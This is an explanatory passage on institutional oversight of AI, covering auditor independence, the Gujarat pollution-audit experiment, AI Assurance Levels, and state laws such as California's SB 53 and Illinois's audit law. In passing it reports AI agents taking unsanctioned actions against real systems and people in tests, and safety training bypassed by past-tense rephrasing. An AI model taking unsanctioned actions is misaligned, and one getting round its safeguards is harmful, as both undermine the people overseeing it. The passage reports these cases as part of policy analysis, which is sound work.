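# Human oversight of AI by institutions: independent monitors, red-team programmes, capability assessments and incident reporting

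## What institutional oversight of AI is

Institutional oversight of AI is the scrutiny of AI systems, and of the companies that develop them, by an organised body with a mandate, procedures and some access to evidence. The body may be a government office, an auditing firm or a non-profit that tests models. Oversight consists mostly of independent monitoring bodies, red-team programmes, regular capability assessments and mandatory incident reporting. Early on, it relied largely on companies' promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most of it was still voluntary, though the European Union, South Korea and California had begun to require parts of it by law.

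Much of the argument is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable systems of the day. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, from writing code to answering medical questions. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they have mostly based it on the amount of computing used in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in an American executive order that President Trump later rescinded. A company that trains frontier models is a frontier developer.

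Many frontier models now run as agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions with tools, such as browsing or running code. An agent can delete a file or place an order itself, whereas a chatbot produces text for someone to read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, warns that a model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. Developers try to contain such behaviour with safeguards, which are measures that limit what a model will do, what it can reach or who can use it. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and cutting off its internet connection.

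### One tool and the people around it

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI tool to rank arriving patients by urgency. A vendor made the tool by adapting a frontier developer's model. A triage nurse sees each recommendation and can overrule it. At the vendor, a safety team tests new versions and reads complaints. A separate program runs alongside the tool and flags odd outputs, such as very different scores for two patients with nearly identical vital signs. A medical regulator can inspect the vendor's records and decide whether and on what terms hospitals may use the tool.

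The nurse provides operator-level oversight, which is supervision of a single AI system or decision by the person using or running it. Policy documents often call this keeping a human in the loop. The nurse is the only one on the list who can see the patient, and may notice a grey face that isn't in the record. But the nurse sees only one hospital's patients, one at a time, usually with others waiting. If the tool slightly underrates chest pain in women, the fault will show up across thousands of cases but may not be visible in any single case.

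The vendor's safety team can look across all those cases, and it knows the tool better than any outsider. But it answers to managers whose revenue depends on hospitals using the tool. This matters even if everyone is honest. An engineer who finds an ambiguous fault a week before launch must argue for a delay to the people who would lose money from it, while most of the harm from a bad launch would fall on people outside the company.

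The flagging program is an automated overseer that can check every output at any hour, but people have to decide beforehand what it checks for. A program that looks for inconsistency will pass a tool that is wrong in the same way every time. The program also cannot determine whether a fault is bad enough to justify taking the tool away from a crowded department, since that depends on what the department would do without the tool and on who will be accountable for the decision.

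Only the regulator's work is institutional oversight in the full sense. Because the regulator is further from the tool, it knows less than the vendor and usually learns of problems later than the nurse, but it can compare vendors and make decisions that bind people who would have preferred a different outcome. Some institutional overseers can do much less. A non-profit tester, for example, may see only what a developer agrees to show it. The regulator will also rely on the other three, and will be tempted to approve a doubtful tool on condition that a nurse signs off each recommendation, because that is the easiest option.

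### Green's case against relying on the operator

Many governments require human oversight of the algorithms they use. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that prescribe such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 require that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word precisely. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

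Green first argues that people assigned to oversee algorithms mostly cannot do what the policies require. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its errors. Judging someone else's prediction, often without seeing how it was made, is harder than making one's own. Green cites a large body of research in which people followed bad automated advice and overrode good advice.

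Green argues that the requirement also makes a poor algorithm look safe to adopt, then shifts blame to the people using it when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the officers partly responsible, but places more of the responsibility on those who chose to deploy the system. Similarly, if a patient died in the triage queue, an inquiry could examine why the nurse accepted the score without examining why the hospital bought the tool.

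Green also finds a logical difficulty in a 2016 ruling of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it upheld the sentence under appeal because, it said, the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is worth consulting only if it may change a decision, and then somebody has to establish that it is good enough, which reminding judges of their discretion does not do.

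Green therefore proposes to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the form of human oversight it plans. It would first rule out uses that no degree of accuracy could make acceptable. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the evidence shows the algorithm to be, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm could take over a decision that needs little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could use the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

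Triage is probably a mixed case, since much of it follows a protocol but some patients don't fit the protocol. Under Green's scheme, the tool's developers would first run laboratory trials with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then with practising nurses. The trials would test whether nurses rank patients better with the tool than without it, rather than how well the tool scores by itself. The hospital would keep recording overrides after adopting the tool. The public, or a body that answers to it, would also have to approve the written case for the tool before it went into use. Green's model for this is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

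Green concedes that better design might make operators more effective, for example by having them commit to a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's, but leaves open how much more effective. The claim that operators fail is based on experiments and field studies, while the claim that institutions would do better is based on reasoning and precedents from related areas of law. None of the policies in the survey required an agency to test people and algorithm together before adoption, so there was no record of results to consult. Although it has not been demonstrated, there is reason to expect better decisions from an institution, because it has time, records from many cases and the option of rejecting an algorithm, and an operator such as a nurse has little of any of these.

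Green was also writing about agencies that choose an algorithm and can be required to explain the choice. The hospital cannot fully explain its choice of a tool built on a frontier model, because much of the relevant knowledge is held by the model's developer, not by the hospital or the tool's vendor.

### The information problem

A frontier developer knows what data went into its model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but outsiders often know none of this. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice. Outsiders cannot get the missing information by building a comparable model, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than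 anything they sell, so even a researcher who tests every public product does not see their most capable systems.

Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored major developers on public transparency in 2024. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for what happens to models once people are using them.

The developer that holds the evidence about a model's safety also gains from releasing it. If it holds the model back for more testing, it may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a faulty model falls on people who never bought it. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compares this to tobacco, where companies' own research confirmed the dangers of smoking while their public statements stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. The report explicitly does not attribute such motives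 to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency. The comparison holds without those motives, because AI developers also know more about their product than buyers do and have a reason to be optimistic about it.

Access to developers' files would solve only part of this, because developers do not fully understand their models either. Tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. So even if the triage vendor disclosed everything it has, the regulator would still not know about the problems nurses will find when they use the system.

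### "Trust but verify"

*California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, traces the state's answer to the information problem to 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and called for an approach with a firmer basis in evidence. The resulting working group's report, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill and recommended the principle "trust but verify".

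In this scheme, trust means that policy starts from what developers know and disclose, since they understand the technology best. Verification means that people with no stake in the results can check those disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish between evaluations by the developer, by contractors it hires and by independent third parties. They want many more third-party evaluations, partly for the independence and partly because thousands of outsiders will think of things that a small team with similar backgrounds will not. But companies' terms of service often forbid the necessary tests, so researchers who expose a flaw risk losing access or being sued. The report proposes a safe harbour, a legal promise that people who test in good faith will not be penalised. It also proposes protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms after release.

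Disclosure can expose trade secrets or security holes. The paper takes this objection seriously but argues that the industry is still far from having to choose between disclosing more and avoiding these risks. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, competitors know some of it, and the most sensitive parts can go to the government alone.

California then passed SB 53, a law that requires transparency about safety practices and incidents, and people disagree about how much verification it contains. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law holds companies to their own commitments but offers no systematic way to find out whether they keep them, so enforcement has to wait for a press story, a whistleblower or a suspicious attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (Singer,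 Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, presents it more favourably, as a division of labour in which companies design and disclose their risk management and government bodies check their claims. It adds that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the law is a sound first step, and less about what it lacks.

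### The four instruments and the cycle they form

A capability assessment is a structured measurement of what a model can do, usually in areas where the ability could cause serious harm. Its results matter most when somebody has already set a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a decision not to release the model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tightened safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed such a threshold. The model underneath the triage tool may have been tested for whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, though no hospital would think to ask about that.

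A red-team programme is an organised effort to make a system fail so that others can fix the failures. Unlike an assessment, which repeats a set measurement, a red team looks for failures that nobody has listed yet. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A red team for the triage tool might include emergency doctors, who would describe a heart attack in the words of a patient convinced it is indigestion.

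Incident reporting covers what happens after an AI system is released. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident, such as a dangerously low score that the nurse happened to catch. A reporting system has to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file it and who receives it. Bommasani and colleagues favour compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, because they think this combination gathers the most evidence.

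An independent monitoring body examines AI developers and does not answer to them. It may be a government office, an auditor or a non-profit, and its powers vary widely. Without such a body, developers are free to ignore the findings of red-team programmes, capability assessments and incident reports.

Before an AI triage tool goes on sale, assessors measure how often it agrees with experienced clinicians, and a red team finds that it misreads hastily written notes. The vendor fixes that fault and releases the tool. Some months later, nurses at three hospitals each report that the tool gave low priority to an elderly patient who had a severe infection but no fever. Each hospital takes its own case for bad luck, but the regulator has all three reports and sees a pattern. It requires the vendor to correct the tool and adds infections without fever to the tests every such tool must pass before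 release. It can also alert other vendors, whose tools may have the same fault, since models from different developers often share weaknesses. For example, a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards frequently works on others.

If somebody reads the incident reports, the next round of testing can start from what the last one missed. Bommasani and colleagues note that running a mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents in the United States, and reviewing the reports, is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

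## What makes a monitoring body independent

A monitoring body is worth having only if the company it examines cannot shape its findings. Legal separation doesn't guarantee this, because a separately owned audit firm may still depend on a developer for its fees, its evidence and its employees' next jobs. To judge a body's independence, it helps to ask who appoints it, who pays it, what it may see, who decides what it publishes, and where its staff come from and go next.

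Suppose the vendor of the triage tool must hire an outside auditor every year and can choose which one. It can ask around and pick a lenient firm. Even without bribery, strict auditors get less work, and after some years most auditors in the market are lenient. A government could appoint the auditor instead, but it may also prefer a particular answer. This is a concern with the US federal testing centre because of its ties to the White House.

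An auditor still has a financial reason to please its client after it is appointed. Even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the auditor's findings, the client may not renew the contract. The pressure grows if one client provides much of the auditor's income or buys other services from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditors were partly checking work that their own colleagues had helped to design.

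Poor access distorts findings even when the auditor is honest. The vendor might show the auditor its newest version while most hospitals run an older one with looser settings. The audit report would be accurate, but readers would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which people mistake a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole. The risk is high with frontier developers, which keep many versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product.

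If the vendor can withhold an unfavourable report, a favourable one is weak evidence, because readers can't know how many unfavourable ones came before it. A vendor that controls publication can also distort a report more subtly, such as by cutting the passage that describes how easy the test was.

Staffing is probably the hardest of the five to get right in AI. A former employee of the vendor knows its weak points, but may also have friends there or own shares in it. An auditor who hopes to work for the vendor has a reason to be lenient. Other professions impose cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between an auditor and a company it audits. But many experts on frontier models hold equity in the companies that make them, and a strict rule could leave too few people to do the work.

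### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from a field experiment in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Under the rules, the state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, when taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that many auditors were not taking them.

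Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For about half the plants, chosen by lot, they changed several things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
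- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

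The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and towards the end the colleges checked some of those plants too. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with 73% of readings just below it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

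Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't have come just from recruiting more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued at plants under the new arrangement, where auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the repeat checks.

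About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator penalising mainly extreme violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. With the most extreme readings capped, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14.

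Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on one another. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take a higher fee and still report falsely. Repeat checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients.

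The problem found in Gujarat applies to AI more readily than the solution does. A developer that picks and pays its auditor creates the same incentive that the Gujarat plants did, and Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying and rotating auditors gives little protection while the client still hires them. The repeat checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second inspector could test the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a number in the regulations. Two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, partly because the answer depends on how hard each team tries to get the model to show that ability. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the checkers, they might run only standard tests.

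Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, many more than there are organisations able to examine a frontier developer. An auditor of a frontier developer also needs time to learn its systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of time. The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could have their electricity cut off, and there is no reason to expect honest reports to change a company's behaviour if nobody acts on them.

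### The Boeing 737 MAX

Authorised Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress had mandated the programme under which the agency delegated this work to manufacturers. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

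Investigators for the House Transportation Committee (2020) found several cases in which these authorised employees had failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems. In 2016, one of them raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds.

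Delegation is defensible because government agencies struggle to match private salaries, manufacturers know their aircraft best, and commercial aviation has a strong safety record overall. But an agency that delegates needs enough expertise and courage to overrule the company. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the House committee's finding that FAA managers instead overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The plane still met the formal requirements. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died", the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, according to Good Morning America.

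### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine frontier developers, and a public body to set standards for the auditors and disqualify bad ones. The auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards. Audits should cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions, because a company with a well-tested public model may also have a riskier internal one.

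The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL) because they vary widely in depth, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" may assume an audit was more thorough than it was.

| Level | What the auditor sees | For how long | What confidence results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs from several versions of one system, with and without some safeguards; a few internal documents; key staff | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring faults in that system, if the company's statements are true |
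| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of several systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents and decision records; staff from several departments | Months at least | Negligence and cherry-picked results would probably show up in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | The full workings of every model; any document, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring data | Several years | Most concealment would come to light |
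| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuously | Even a determined and well-funded deception would probably fail |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilful tester might still have found one, and the company might have other systems it did not mention. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and confirms that the tested model is the one customers get, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is being deliberately deceptive.

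AAL-3 removes the need for most of that trust. One method is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power to check whether any of it went into an undisclosed training run. A very sceptical outsider could still object that the company might have tampered with the monitoring equipment, and AAL-4 is meant to answer that objection. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

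They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be feasible by the middle of that year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have relevant experience and also a stake in the market they describe.

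The proposal tightens its independence rules as the levels rise, but it requires funding from someone other than the company only at AAL-3. This is understandable, since few people would fund a market that barely exists. But it makes protection weakest at the lower levels, where the auditor relies most on what the company chooses to say. In Gujarat, payment by the client was enough to corrupt even short, simple inspections. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem at every level, and called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying, such as payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry.

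### What outside assessors had in January 2026

Most outside assessors at that time could only send a model requests and read its answers, as any ordinary customer could. A few received models before release, though rarely more than a few weeks before, and some had only days to test them. Developers rarely if ever let them see training data, the model's internal workings or even basic documents about how it was trained.

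British and American government institutes and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, got the deepest access. In these pilots, some assessors could read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or test versions with fewer safeguards. METR also reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach AAL-1, which is the minimum they recommend and was about the highest level any audit had reached.

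The arrangements also fell short on the other questions. Developers chose their assessors and, along with philanthropists, funded them. Confidential contracts governed what an assessor could publish. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them. An assessor who wanted to see the next model had to stay on good terms with its developer. Outsiders therefore had little way to tell whether any assessor had softened a finding, though none of this proves that one did.

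### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate these companies' safety practices (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York's lawmakers had considered a similar audit requirement for the RAISE Act but dropped it. Neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires annual outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

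From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year. These are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on new models when it releases them, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents to the state, because that duty is in a different section, but the framework must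 describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

The act lets the developer choose its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. But the state does not accredit auditors, and a developer may keep the same one indefinitely.

The developer also pays the auditor. The act forbids fees that depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most direct ways of buying a favourable report, but Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on results-based fees insufficient, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring in next year's work. The act already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the law. Illinois legislators could collect auditors' fees the same way and pay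 auditors from a common fund, as Gujarat did in the experiment.

The act looks stronger on access, because the auditor is allowed to see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. That goes well beyond what most assessors had in January 2026. It is less clear whether the phrase covers hands-on testing of models or only documents, and the act sets out no procedure for settling disputes about this. The requirement to assess a company's internal controls resembles the organisational side of an AAL-2 audit, but a developer could probably satisfy the act with much less technical testing than AAL-2 involves.

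The developer publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Nobody has to confirm that the cuts are fair, whereas Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to attest that any public summary is fair.

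The audit report must list everyone involved in the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. There is no cooling-off period, so a person could leave a developer's safety team in March and audit that team in April, provided the report disclosed the conflict and no financial interest remained.

If a developer fails to have the audit done, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales and about the price of one AAL-2 audit. The publicity of a lawsuit may worry such a company more than the fine.

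### Objections to outside audits

Developers can reasonably fear for their trade secrets, since an auditor who works for several of them could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. Buyers in a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. The Illinois act lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises, forbid them to take copies, and even restrict their note-taking. These limits protect the company but make the audit harder to repeat, because a second auditor would have few records to start from.

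Security is a more serious worry, because a thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Each person with deep access adds another way the weights could be stolen. Auditors can reduce this risk by working inside secure computing environments that let them run tests without taking anything away. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can do most of their work without the weights, so security is a stronger objection to the higher levels than to anything Illinois requires.

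There are also few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. If every developer wanted an audit at the highest levels, the existing organisations could not meet the demand, though they could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels with help from academics and specialist subcontractors. Illinois has given the market until 2028 to grow. Growing too fast is also risky, because a legal deadline creates demand for quick, shallow audits. The shortage also makes independence rules harder to satisfy. One compromise in the proposal would let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company.

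The hardest objection to answer is that such audits mostly check a company against its own promises. Illinois now has the systematic check that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from California's law. The Illinois act lists subjects that a company's framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but lets the company set those thresholds. Since failing to follow its own framework is a violation, a cautious company that promises a lot takes a greater legal risk than one that promises little.

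Defenders of the law can answer that checking promises is useful in itself, as the false reports in Gujarat suggest. A developer that weakens its framework must also publish the change and justify it within 30 days, so competitors and journalists will notice. And legislators can add firmer standards later. Brundage and colleagues mention, without endorsing it, a proposal in which governments would set an acceptable level of risk and private bodies would work out how to stay below it. Until Illinois adopts something similar, an auditor who thinks a developer's threshold is reckless can report whether the company respected it, but the act provides no standard for calling the threshold itself a violation.

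## What existing oversight bodies can demand and forbid

An auditor's finding that a developer's safety threshold is reckless matters only if somebody can act on it. The weakest oversight bodies can only ask for access and take what the developer offers. Stronger ones can legally require the developer to hand over information. Some can publish what they find, which exposes the developer to scrutiny from its customers, the press and the courts. Fewer can order repairs, and the strongest power is to block a release or take a model off the market. The medical regulator in the triage example has all of these powers over the vendor. Only the European Union's AI Office comes close to having them over the frontier developer whose model the vendor adapted.

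Most governments have started with weak forms of oversight. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen address at least three of the study's four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models have the power to act on the results. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

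*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, scores 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI. It finds that most are fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% have stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed.

The bodies that matter most to frontier developers compare as follows.

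| Body | Where its authority comes from | What it can demand | What it can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research | Agreements with developers | Nothing | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government department, without a statute of its own | Nothing | Nothing |
| CAISSI (United States) | The Commerce Department, through voluntary agreements | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | No release, but fines of up to $1 million per violation |
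| New York's new office and attorney general | The RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | No release, but fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act | Documents, and access to the model itself | Continued sale of a model in the EU |

### Testers who work by invitation

METR and Apollo Research get unusually deep access to frontier models, but only because developers agree to give it. If a developer refused, they could do little except criticize it publicly. Their reputation gives them some leverage, since people might trust a developer less for turning them away, but a developer that cares more about its launch date than about criticism can still refuse.

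The UK AI Security Institute has far more money and the standing of a government body, but no more legal power. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and it cannot make a company hand over a model. It can publish its findings, and some have been awkward. According to Schwab and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people 19 times across ten test runs.

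When access is voluntary, a developer that trusts a tester may offer things that no legislator would have thought to require. The two can also change the arrangement in an afternoon, but the developer can end it just as easily.

### The American centre

The United States government's testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

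The centre has access to models because developers have agreed to provide it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Under the newer agreements, companies also supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which gives the centre better access than most outside assessors had at the start of the year.

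An executive order of early June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies could examine models before release. It gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times noted in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, the White House discussed a draft of its model-vetting framework with several large technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to make the framework public, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is.

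*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, described a centre in poor shape. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

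Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did, because the centre no longer publishes.

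The loss of publication matters more for CAISSI than it would for a body with legal powers, which could do some good in private by ordering repairs. CAISSI can only test and advise, so unless the developer agrees with its findings, it depends on other people learning about them. The Associated Press draws a comparison with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards.

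The centre's budget is also small for the job. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, all of it would pay for 16 to 33 audits of the most limited kind each year, leaving nothing for writing standards.

### Fines in California and New York

State officials can compel some information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee the same kind of company. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted for maximum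 fines ten times as high, but the governor negotiated them down.

Neither state can order a developer to retrain a model or keep it off the market, and neither can Illinois, although it requires audits. Developers can be fined for failing to disclose information, making false statements or breaking their own commitments. A developer that honestly describes a dangerous model and follows its own lenient framework may therefore be complying with the law.

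Still, these duties are law, and a company cannot drop them when its strategy changes. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses that SB 53 is a law in force with its own definitions and penalties, which is more than any federal proposal has offered so far. A company preparing to sell shares or seeking government contracts may also fear a lawsuit more than the fine.

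### The EU's power to withdraw a model

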